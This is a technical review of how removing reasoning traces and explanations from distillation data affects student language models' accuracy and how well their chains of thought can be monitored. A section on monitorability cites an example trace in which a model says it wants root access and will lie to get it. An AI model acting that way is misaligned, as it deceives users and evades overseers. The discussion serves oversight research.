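# Removing Reasoning and Explanations from Distillation Data: Effects on What Student Models Learn and How Well They Can Be Overseen

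## What a distillation target contains and what can be removed

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to move some of a large model's ability into a smaller and cheaper one. With language models, they collect questions, have the teacher write responses, and fine-tune the student (continue its training on a small specialised dataset) until it produces similar text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems.

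A reasoning model first writes a trace, which is a chain of thought in ordinary language, often between special tags. It then writes a visible response, which usually contains the answer and some reasons addressed to the user (the explanation). A developer who assembles a distillation dataset can include all of this or cut parts of it. People use "trained without reasoning" to describe quite different cuts, so it helps to show them on a single record.

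### The record and its loss

A distillation record consists of a question *x*, a trace *r*, an explanation *e* and an answer *a*. The trace and the explanation can look alike, but the trace is closer to the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) place the model's internal activations closest, followed by the raw trace, any summary that a provider releases in place of the trace, and finally the user-facing explanation. Each step away from the computation can lose the original's hedging and backtracking, or add coherence that the original lacked. Code comments count as explanation because they are part of the visible answer.

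Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The developer chooses which positions count. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, write the average penalty over a chosen set *M* of positions as

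$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where *y* is the whole sequence, *y*<sub>*t*</sub> the token at position *t*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> everything before it, and *θ* the student's adjustable parameters. Tokens in *M* are targets. Tokens outside *M* are context: the student reads them and pays nothing for failing to predict them. Leaving tokens in the sequence but out of *M* is loss masking.

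Because training averages over the positions in *M*, deleting a trace also increases the weight on the answer. Suppose a record has a 195-token trace, a 5-token answer and no explanation. In full-trace training, *M* has 200 positions and the answer gets 5/200, or 2.5%, of the weight. In answer-only training, the answer gets all the weight, which is forty times as much. An experiment that compares only these two conditions cannot separate the effect of removing 195 tokens of demonstration from the effect of increasing the weight on the answer.

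If a 45-token explanation precedes the 5-token answer, deleting the trace leaves the explanation with 90% of the weight in the training loss and the answer with 10%. A student trained "without traces" on such data still learns mostly from reasons, so it matters whether a study removed the explanations too.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, make the imbalance adjustable. They add a second loss, averaged over answer positions alone, and mix it with the ordinary one:

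$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

At their usual setting of *α* = 0.15, the answer's share in the 200-token record rises from 2.5% to about 17%. Their averages run over a whole training batch, so a record's share also depends on the lengths of the other records in the batch. If one answer-only record of 5 tokens shares a batch with one full-trace record of 200, the short record accounts for 5 of the 205 positions in the ordinary loss, or 2.4%. All of these percentages are shares of positions, which are only a rough guide to influence because a trace token that the student already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the update.

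### Five forms of one record

Suppose the question is: pens cost £2 for three, so what do twelve pens cost?

| Form of the record | Text after the question | Positions in *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | *Trace:* Twelve pens is four lots of three. Four lots at £2 is £8. Check: £8 over twelve is 67p each, £2 over three is 67p. Fine. *Explanation:* Twelve pens make four sets at £2 a set. *Answer:* £8 | Trace, explanation, answer |
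| Trace removed | *Explanation:* Twelve pens make four sets at £2 a set. *Answer:* £8 | Explanation, answer |
| Trace and explanation removed | *Answer:* £8 | Answer |
| Trace kept but masked | Same text as the whole record | Explanation and answer, or the answer alone |
| Trace rewritten by another model | *Trace:* 12 ÷ 3 = 4 sets, and 4 × 2 = 8. *Explanation* and *answer* as before | New trace, explanation, answer |

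In code, the explanation may be a single comment. A function that uses `days > 30` to test whether a bill is late might carry the comment "day 30 itself is still on time". Deleting the comment doesn't change how the program runs, but it removes from the data the reason for writing "greater than" instead of "at least".

Masking a trace and deleting it can leave the student with the same targets but change what it learns. If the trace is deleted, the student has to get from the question to "£8" without any intermediate text, whereas if the trace is masked, the student predicts "£8" just after reading "Four lots at £2 is £8" and could copy it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised answer in their own method may be recoverable from the teacher's text, so success during training cannot show that the student is reasoning. The masked tokens also still affect learning, because the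 student uses its internal states at the trace positions to predict the answer, and gradients from the answer's loss flow back through those states.

Developers can also reverse the mask and train students on the teacher's reasoning without its final output. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) did this with summaries of court opinions. In the first attempt, the model often went on writing reasoning when asked for a summary. The study fixed this by keeping the ordinary summarization prompt during training and computing the loss over reasoning tokens only.

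When the student is a reasoning model, its text format has a slot for the trace, so a developer who deletes the trace must still decide how to handle the slot. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) compares leaving an empty pair of opening and closing tags with omitting the tags. If the empty pair is in *M*, the developer is training the student to write an empty trace, even if no one intended that.

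*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes two existing ways to produce rewritten traces. In trace inversion, a specially trained model reconstructs detailed reasoning from the question, the answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. The other method produces answer-conditioned traces, in which a model receives the correct answer first and then writes reasoning that leads to it. *TraceForge* (2026) also keeps a strong teacher's answer and synthesizes new reasoning for it, in the native style of a particular model family. In all these cases, the answer and the reasoning may come from different sources, and a student trained on the pair learns from both.

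### Why developers take reasoning out

The oldest motive for removing reasoning traces is cost, because traces are long and every token adds to the bill. Often the developer has no choice because the teacher's raw traces aren't available. Anthropic, for example, shows users of its Claude models at most a summary of the raw chain of thought, and says it encrypts the thinking to hinder unauthorized distillation.

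Data cleaning removes traces one at a time. In *Beyond the Answer*, the student drafts its own reasoning, a second model edits the drafts, and a frozen copy of the student checks whether each candidate trace leads it to the verified answer. If no candidate passes and the original draft was also wrong, Li and colleagues keep the question and verified answer but leave the trace empty. The resulting dataset mixes records with and without traces, and the answer-only records are concentrated among questions that were difficult for the student.

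Twist and colleagues point out that many of the datasets companies use to customize models never contained traces, because they are ordinary instruction-response pairs. Their own chemistry data has an explanation before each answer but no trace, so it matches the "trace removed" row of the table. The effect on the student is the same as if someone had removed the traces.

### From soft targets to written reasons

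*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term "distillation" in work on networks that classified images and speech sounds and did not generate text. The student learned from labels and from the teacher's full set of output probabilities, called "soft targets". For example, given an image of a BMW, the teacher assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain information about how the teacher generalizes. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match the soft targets of a large network. The large network made 67.

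Text sampled from a language model contains no such probabilities, only the tokens the teacher wrote. By 2023 researchers were training students on the teacher's reasons as well as its labels. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM write a rationale and a label for each question, then trained small T5 models to produce each as a separate task. A prefix on the input specified which one to produce, and the combined loss was L<sub>label</sub> + λL<sub>rationale</sub>. Because the tasks were separate, the finished student could give the label without writing any reasoning. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this method used 12.5% of the data and beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it.

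Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, trained the student to write its reasoning before the answer, an approach that later became standard. Before training, their main student, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, could not beat random guessing when prompted to reason. After training with correct labels available and 30 sampled chains per question, it scored 83.8% on QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physics, compared with 59.0% for a student trained on labels alone. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, the scores were 67.0% and 60.2%. The number of chains mattered a great deal, since with only one per question the OpenBookQA score was 50.0%, well below the label-only student's.

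A separate line of work removes part of the input. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) started with a prompt of about 4,600 words showing a helpful assistant in conversation. They then fine-tuned a model to match the prompted model's probabilities without being given the prompt. This method, called context distillation, generates outputs with an instruction in the prompt, then trains a model on them with the instruction removed. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) extended it to reasoning traces in *Learning by Distilling Context*. Their teacher model is given detailed instructions and generates its reasoning in a scratch-pad before answering. A filter then removes the scratch-pad, and the student learns to produce the answer from the question alone, without the instructions or scratch-pad.

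A student can learn much of the effect of instructions that have been removed from its input. In one of Snell and colleagues' experiments on following task instructions, a student that saw only the raw input scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, measured by overlap with reference answers. The teacher, which saw the instructions, scored 43.4. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the student did better than the prompted model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly on its own, 66.4% with an optimized prompt, and 71.0% without a prompt after ordinary context distillation. The paper's variant, in which the student writes the responses and the prompted teacher scores each token, reached 76.3%. Someone inspecting a dataset built by context distillation would not find the instruction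 that shaped every response.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Traces matter for more than accuracy because people also read them to check on models. Three properties of that reading are easy to confuse.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A trace gets 0 if it is gibberish or wholly in a different language from the question, and 4 if the user can follow all of it. The score does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace that pursues wrong approaches can still score 4 if it is readable.

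Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. One test, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), inserts a mistake into the trace and lets the model continue from there. In the pen example, a tester would change "Four lots at £2 is £8" to "Four lots at £2 is £9". If the model still answers £8 without mentioning the error, its answer probably did not depend on the written steps.

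Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a trace in which the model states that it wants root access to the user's computer and will lie to get it. A monitor should catch this, but whether it does depends on the monitor as well as the trace. Li and colleagues therefore require a monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases that were not used to develop it.

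Their two case studies show why evidence for one property is not evidence for another. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed code for security holes. Erasing a direction in its activations linked to the step of identifying a vulnerability changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random directions were erased. This is modest evidence that the stated step was connected to the answer. But a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it saw the code, the trace, the answer and the reference solution. Always picking the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. In the second study, a monitor correctly distinguished cases where an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer from cases where it had not, but the study did not verify that the traces were faithful. A rule that used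 only the final answer did just as well.

That last detail matters for students that write no trace. Legibility and faithfulness of a trace don't apply to them, but monitorability still does, because a monitor can use the answer.

### Two facts about the student

The effect of removing reasoning from distillation data depends heavily on whether the student could already reason before training. The OPT model of 2023 learned to work step by step from the teacher's reasoning chains, and label-only data contained no examples of this. A recent student such as Qwen3-8B has already learned to reason step by step before distillation, and answer-only data may strengthen that habit, leave it unchanged or suppress it. Findings from the older experiments therefore may not apply to current models.

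The effect of removing reasoning from the training data also depends on whether the student writes a trace when tested. Singh and colleagues compute the loss on the answer alone, but their students still generate their own reasoning at evaluation. Snell and colleagues also train on the final answer alone, but their student answers immediately. Students that reason first get more computation before answering, so a gap in scores between the two kinds of student may come from the test conditions rather than the training data. Only the students that reason first produce a trace for an overseer to read.

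## When answer-only training costs accuracy

Most experiments change a student's training targets and its test-time computation at once, so this section begins with a simple problem where the effect of the targets is easy to see.

### Parity, with and without running totals

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. The string 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 has four ones, so its parity is 0. An answer-only record would hold the string and its parity, 0. A record with steps would also hold the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

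At every step, the running total flips if the next bit of the string is 1 and otherwise stays the same. Each new total therefore depends on only two bits, the previous total and the next bit, which have four possible combinations. If the total starts at 0, this record happens to contain all four, and a student that learns the rule from it can compute the parity of a string of any length. The bare answer gives the student one bit of information about a function of all eight inputs, which have 256 possible settings (2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* inputs).

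In a harder version, only some of the bits count toward the parity, and the student has to work out which. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies strings of *d* bits in which a hidden half count. Any two different subsets give the same parity on exactly half of all strings, so a student that has found every relevant bit except one still scores 50%, no better than guessing. Gradient descent relies on small improvements in the loss, and here the loss barely improves until the subset is exactly right. Slightly more than *d* error-free examples usually determine the subset, and a program that solves linear equations can recover it from them, but gradient descent has no efficient way to find it.

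Intermediate targets divide the search into smaller ones. Wies and colleagues give the network the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the next two, and so on, and then combine these results in pairs until one is left. With 100 input bits, the network first has to find the right pair among 4,950. Without the intermediate targets, it has to find the right 50 bits among about 10<sup>29</sup> possible subsets. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can learn the task from the intermediate parities in a number of updates polynomial in *d*. When the network is trained on the final answer alone, the number grows exponentially.

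At test time the network must use its own intermediate results, so errors can accumulate. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so fifty steps that each fail 0.1% of the time give a final error rate of at most 5%. The proof also requires each step to depend on only a few earlier results, because the amount of training required grows exponentially with that number. A trace that goes directly from the question to a nearly finished solution would therefore help much less.

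The same argument covers every function computable in polynomial time, provided the data show enough of the intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone.

### How many examples a student needs

Intermediate steps can make the search easier, as with parity, and they can also reduce the number of examples a student needs, even if it has unlimited time to search. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models the teacher as a fixed rule *f* that maps the text so far to the next token. Applying *f* to a question *T* times produces *T* tokens, the last of which is the answer. The student is given a class of candidate rules that includes *f*, and its training data contain either only the last token or all *T*. In both cases, the student is evaluated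 only on its answers to new questions.

The number of examples depends on how flexible the class is. One measure is its VC dimension *D*, the largest number of inputs on which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. To get the error rate down to *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a student that sees only answers needs at most

$$m_{\text{answer}} = O\!\left(\frac{T D \log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

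examples, and a student that sees the steps needs at most

$$m_{\text{steps}} = O\!\left(\frac{D \log T \,\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With *D* = 10 and *T* = 1,000, the factor *TD* is 10,000 and *D* log *T* is about 69. They differ because every step in a record is an example of the same rule, *f*. A set of *m* records contains *mT* places where *f* produced a token, and a class of VC dimension *D* can label those places in only about (*mT*)<sup>*D*</sup> ways. The number of records needed depends on the logarithm of that count, so it grows only logarithmically with *T*. Without the steps, the student has to learn a function from question to answer, and the class of those functions can have a VC dimension about *T* times as large.

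The larger number at least partly reflects a real need for more examples. Joshi and colleagues show that for any *D* and *T* there is a class on which any learner given fewer than *TD*/2 answer-only examples will, with at least 80% probability, be wrong on at least a quarter of new questions.

Other classes carry no such penalty. If the class contains a finite number of rules, the same bound holds with and without steps, and it doesn't depend on *T*:

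$$m \le \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta)\right)$$

where |*F*| is the number of rules. A neural network with finite-precision weights is technically a finite class, although for a model with billions of weights the bound is too large to be of practical use. Answers are also nearly as good as steps when the class has a small Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of flexibility that comes from the theory of learning one example at a time. In these cases removing the steps may cost few extra examples, but the computation can still become much harder. With the steps visible, fitting the whole process is tractable whenever fitting a single next-token rule is tractable, and Joshi and colleagues show that this isn't always true when only the answers are visible.

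For students that see the steps, *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a later proof that a finite VC dimension is enough to remove the dependence on length altogether. According to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), that bound is weaker in another respect, because it replaces *D* with *D* multiplied by the VC dimension of the "dual" class, in which rules and inputs swap roles.

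These bounds treat all traces alike, but some traces reveal more than others. Suppose a wrong rule gives a different answer from the right one on 1% of questions but different steps on 40%. A student that sees only answers needs about 100 examples, on average, to find one that exposes the wrong rule, while a student that also sees the steps needs two or three. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a quantity, *I*(*ε*), that measures how well traces and answers together separate the right rule from rules with an error rate above *ε*. The number of examples needed scales as *d*/*I*(*ε*), where *d* is the size of the class, compared with the usual *d*/*ε* for answers alone. If the steps add nothing, the two are about the same. In simulations with finite automata and iterated linear thresholds, two simple kinds of rule, the number of examples needed closely matched this prediction.

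Most of the assumptions behind these results don't hold in distillation. Joshi and colleagues assume that the teacher never makes a mistake, that the student's model class contains the teacher's rule, and that every trace has the same length and records the computation exactly. Real traces contain mistaken steps, and real students are pre-trained, which may already supply the missing steps. The theory shows that removing reasoning can make long chains of simple operations much harder to learn, but experiments are needed to measure how much it harms a pre-trained language model.

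### One teacher with its reasoning on and off

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a single teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, respond to every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The students were Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. At each size, one student trained on the traces and answers produced with reasoning on, and another trained on the responses produced with it off. The study did this with 1.3 million general-purpose prompts and again with 300,000 maths prompts.

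The tests used 18 benchmarks. Twelve fall into four families by subject (general or maths) and format (open-ended or multiple choice). The other six cover law, code and physics. A jury of three models graded only the final answer, so a student got no credit for writing a long trace. The table lists scores without traces first, then with them.

| Training data and test family | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
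|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data: open-ended maths | 17.7 / 22.4 | 39.9 / 55.4 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 53.6 / 74.7 |
| General data: multiple-choice maths | 28.6 / 29.9 | 60.3 / 70.9 | 63.9 / 85.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 |
| General data: open-ended general | 24.9 / 41.3 | 52.2 / 64.7 | 56.4 / 70.4 | 66.1 / 74.2 |
| General data: multiple-choice general | 49.6 / 43.5 | 72.0 / 75.6 | 79.1 / 84.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 |
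| Maths data: open-ended maths | 14.5 / 9.2 | 45.5 / 57.5 | 59.6 / 73.6 | 66.3 / 81.3 |
| Maths data: multiple-choice maths | 28.2 / 20.0 | 65.2 / 72.2 | 78.9 / 87.3 | 83.8 / 91.4 |
| Maths data: open-ended general | 31.8 / 8.2 | 59.8 / 48.6 | 66.5 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 69.2 |
| Maths data: multiple-choice general | 45.7 / 30.8 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 76.5 / 83.2 | 81.5 / 90.3 |

Traces helped in 28 of 40 comparisons when the 1.5-billion-parameter student is included. The 14-billion-parameter student trained on general data scored 53.6 on open-ended maths without traces and 74.7 with them. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with traces scored 55.4, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter student trained without them. Boizard and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a different teacher (Nemotron-Super-49B) and Gemma 3 students, and reported the same pattern.

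The smallest students are the clearest exception. After training on maths data, the 0.5-billion-parameter student did worse with traces than without them in all four families, and on open-ended general questions its score fell from 31.8 to 8.2. Students' outputs were 1.5 to 2 times as long when their answers were wrong as when they were right. The smaller models often explored dead ends or restated the problem. They seem to have learned to write reasoning as long as the teacher's, but not to make progress with it.

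The students without traces trained on separate responses that the teacher wrote with its reasoning mode off, not on the same responses with the reasoning removed. These separate responses often included worked steps. For example, with reasoning off, the teacher finds the limit of ((*n* − 10)/(*n* + 1))<sup>3*n*+1</sup> in numbered steps, reaching *e*<sup>−33</sup> in 1,417 characters, compared with 11,225 characters with reasoning on. A student trained on the shorter response still sees a full demonstration. The accuracy gap would probably be wider if the short responses contained only final answers.

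There is also a bias in the other direction. The teacher probably gets more of the hard questions wrong with its reasoning mode off, and training on those wrong answers will lower the student's accuracy independently of the missing trace.

Students trained on traces also wrote outputs 7 to 15 times as long at test time. Some of their advantage must come from this extra computation, but results from one mixed dataset suggest that not all of it does. That dataset shuffled together records with and without traces. When 25–50% of the records had traces, the students improved substantially on maths while still giving short responses, so they had learned something from the traces that they could use without writing long ones. Hsieh and colleagues' T5 students had shown a similar benefit in 2023, learning from rationales but giving only labels at test time. Once more than half the records had traces,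 the Qwen students wrote long reasoning by default.

### Deleting the reasoning and keeping the rest

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) removed the reasoning from records of the teacher's finished runs. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, carried out tasks on six self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository. They kept the 2,322 runs that a judge model marked as successful, which gave 16,353 training steps. Each step originally contained what the agent saw, about 1,000 characters of reasoning, and an action such as a click. After training, the student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 381 new tasks from WebArena, a standard test that uses the same sites.

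The student completed 31.0% of the tasks before any fine-tuning and 41.5% after training on the full records. When it was trained on the same actions with the reasoning deleted, it completed 33.6%, so three quarters of the gain disappeared. Deleting the reasoning lowered the score more than discarding most of the data did. A student trained on 715 runs with full reasoning scored 37.0%, though with only 285 runs the score fell to 32.0%.

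Truncating the reasoning lowered the student's score more than removing it did. The student scored 31.0% when Lù and Reddy cut each block of reasoning at 500 characters and 26.8% when they cut it at 250. They suggest that the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought, which may be worse than learning to act without any written reasoning. With 381 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The difference between no reasoning and the 500-character version is only ten tasks and could easily be chance, but the drop to 26.8% is less likely to be chance.

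The same study also bears on teachers whose full reasoning is hidden. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning didn't get longer, and the student trained on it scored only 24.4%. Lù and Reddy hypothesize that the teacher did more of its thinking internally and put a summary in the visible text. They didn't test this directly, and the teacher itself was less successful at the tasks with the larger budget.

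Cutting a reasoning trace off partway is sometimes no worse for accuracy than deleting it. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) compared full traces with three replacements: a compressed version written by another model, a version cut off partway, and nothing. They kept only the teacher's verified correct responses, about 283,000 from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so every version of a record led to the same correct answer. The answer-only records contain just the final answer. The researchers trained some students on these records with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and trained all the weights of others. The table shows overall accuracy in percent. Its compressed traces were written by Llama-3.3-70B and are about 14% as long as the originals.

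| Student and method | Full trace | Compressed | Truncated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, all weights | 86.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 71.5 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, all weights | 53.2 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 0.1 |

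In the LoRA runs, answer-only training lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points. Truncated traces were worse than no traces for Llama but better for both Qwen students. The web-agent result therefore seems to hold only for some students and tasks.

When answer-only training updated all the weights, both Qwen students kept generating text until they hit the 8,192-token limit on 99.9% of questions. Llama stopped after two tokens but got only 18.1% right, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Griot and colleagues suggest that these base models may need a different training setup to learn to answer directly. The three runs reflect that setup more than the value of reasoning, so the LoRA rows are the better guide to how much accuracy students lose without the traces.

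The drop in accuracy does not show up in the training loss. A Qwen3.5-9B student trained on answers alone had a lower final loss (0.289) than one trained on full traces (0.314), although its accuracy was far worse. Short answers can be easy to predict on average even when the student gets the important questions wrong.

### Where removal costs much, little or nothing

The overall scores in *Compress-Distill* hide enormous differences between subjects. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA, again in percent:

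| Subject | Full trace | Answer only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 94.3 | 31.9 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning tests outside the training datasets | 92.2 | 76.5 | 15.7 |
| Medicine | 75.5 | 65.3 | 10.2 |
| Knowledge tests outside the training datasets | 85.4 | 79.9 | 5.5 |
| Common sense | 84.8 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| Science | 94.5 | 91.1 | 3.4 |

This is roughly what we would expect from the parity example. A maths word problem takes several small calculations, each of which depends on an earlier one, and they are hard to work out from the final number. A multiple-choice science question may need only a fact that the student learned in pre-training. Without traces, the 0.8-billion-parameter student's maths score also fell much more than its science score (from 59.6% to 7.5%, compared with 72.5% to 64.5%).

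Format could explain part of this, because some of the maths tests require a numerical answer while the science questions are multiple-choice. But *Scale or Reason?* includes multiple-choice tests in both subjects. For its 7-billion-parameter students trained on general data, leaving out traces lowered accuracy by 21.8 points on multiple-choice maths and 21.3 on open-ended maths, compared with 5.2 on general multiple choice. Boizard and colleagues conclude that format matters more than subject, but they are judging whether traces are worth the computation they require. For accuracy at a fixed student size, subject seems to matter at least as much as format.

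The loss of accuracy also depends on what remains in the answer. In *Scale or Reason?*, removing traces lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score on open-ended maths by 21.1 points when it trained on general data, but by 15.0 when it trained on maths data, where the short responses often contain worked solutions. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. In the web-agent records, deletion left only an action, and most of the benefit of training disappeared.

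A loss of accuracy can also go unnoticed if the test resembles the training data. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), Li and colleagues trained one OPT student to label film reviews as positive or negative and another to write reasoning first. The label-only student scored slightly higher on the ordinary test set, 96.1% against 95.5%. They then tested both students on a contrast set, in which annotators had made small edits to the reviews that usually reversed the correct label. The label-only student dropped to 81.6%, while the student that reasoned scored 92.0%. The label-only student had apparently relied more on surface features that happened to go with each label.

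In the same study, a student that had learned to reason on three other tasks scored 79.6% on a sentiment task it hadn't trained on. Its counterpart without reasoning scored 0%, but only because it didn't recognize the new format and gave answers that weren't among the options, so the gap is weak evidence of how well each understood the task. When both students learned from the teacher's unfiltered outputs, some of which were wrong, the label-only student scored 59.8% on OpenBookQA, a question-answering test, and the reasoning student scored 57.8%. Reasoning traces also don't always help on unfamiliar data, since answer-only students have beaten full-trace students there in reranking, where a model sorts search results by relevance.

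Removing reasoning traces can improve the performance of a very small student, as the 0.5-billion-parameter results show, or of a student trained on one subject and tested on another. In *Scale or Reason?*, students of every size trained on maths data did better on open-ended general questions when the data had no traces. The difference shrank from 23.6 points for the smallest student to 1.6 for the largest.

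Training on long traces can also hurt a student that then hits its token limit, but in *Compress-Distill* shortening the traces worked better than removing them. The Llama student trained with LoRA on full Qwen traces hit the limit on 15.4% of test questions. It scored 45.8% on maths, compared with 58.1% when trained on compressed traces and 13.1% when trained on answers alone.

Each of these comparisons is between students of the same size. Traces in *Scale or Reason?* were 5 to 20 times as long as the short responses, so a developer could use the same computation to train a larger student without traces, if their hardware can hold it. On open-ended maths, the 7-billion-parameter student without traces did about as well as the 1.5-billion-parameter student with them, and training it took 1.6 times less computation. On general multiple choice, a 7-billion-parameter student without traces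 needed a fifth of the training computation of a 3-billion-parameter student with them for similar accuracy. For the computation they required, traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks with students of at least 7 billion parameters.

Removing most of the traces may reduce accuracy very little. Boizard and colleagues also trained students first on short responses and then on records with traces. When only the last 25% of the records had traces, the students kept most of the accuracy gain. The main exceptions were the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter students on general multiple choice, where full-trace training had not improved accuracy.

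## Which parts of a trace the student learns from

A developer who deletes a trace removes several things. In the pen example, "Four lots at £2 is £8" is a correct step towards the answer. The check at the end demonstrates a method that would help on other problems. Words such as "lots" link the question to division, in any order. A student that writes a few dozen tokens before answering also gets a few dozen more rounds of computation, even if the tokens mean nothing. Several experiments try to separate these components by damaging one and keeping the others.

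### Where in the record the signal is

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) kept each record whole and varied only which tokens the student was trained to predict. The records came from two public datasets written by DeepSeek-R1. The students, Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned from this text and from the token probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model. The researchers tested the students on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of hard competition maths problems.

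Students scored lowest when the loss covered only the answer, and adding the question helped only a little. They did much better whenever the loss included the trace, and the trace alone worked about as well as the whole record. The "answer" in these records is a written-out solution, about 470 tokens long in the larger dataset, so even the lowest-scoring students learned from explanations. During training, those students could also read the teacher's trace while predicting the answer, but at test time they had to write their own, which the loss had never trained them to do.

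Training on the trace alone still teaches the student to answer, because the trace usually contains the final answer. GPT-5.1 checked 100 records from each dataset and found that the trace and the answer section gave the same final answer in all 100 records from one dataset and 99 from the other.

Chen and colleagues also trained students on only the first half of each record, discarding everything after it, including the answer. Across five datasets, these students kept on average 91% of the accuracy of students trained on full records. In one of the better cases, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 32.2% on AIME 2024 instead of 33.5%; in the worst, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 17.6% instead of 23.3%. The 91% somewhat overstates how much of the benefit of training remained, since it includes whatever accuracy the students had before training. Students trained on the last half did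 far worse, but that half usually lacks the question too.

One explanation is that the first half already contains most of the solution. GPT-5.1 located the first appearance of the correct answer, on average, between 41% and 56% of the way through the record, depending on the dataset. Much of the rest was checking and restating. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answer appeared slightly later in Nemotron than in SkyT1, yet students kept 91–97% of their accuracy with half of each Nemotron record and only 75–90% with half of each SkyT1 record. Chen and colleagues note that SkyT1's answer sections more often contain reasoning that is missing from the trace.

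These results seem to conflict with Lù and Reddy's web-agent experiment, where cutting each block of reasoning at 500 characters, about half its average length, gave a lower score than deleting it. The difference is probably due to what followed the cut. The half-records ended there, so the student never saw an unfinished trace lead to an answer, whereas the web-agent records went straight from unfinished reasoning to an action. However, the truncated traces of Griot and colleagues also led straight to an answer, and only one of their three students did worse with them than with no trace. Testing this explanation properly would require training one student on both kinds of truncated record. Until someone does that, differences between the students and tasks remain a possible explanation.

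### Useful words and room to compute

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) used much smaller students: GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about common sense, elementary science and everyday physics. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct label and wrote a rationale of about 36 tokens, so the traces were answer-conditioned.

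Some students learned to write the rationale and then the label. Others learned to write the label first. At test time a label-first student has already answered before it could write any reasoning, so it gets no extra computation. The researchers then shuffled the tokens of each rationale, or replaced the rationale with 15 selected words. These are GPT-2's scores in percent:

| What GPT-2 learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
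|---|---|---|---|
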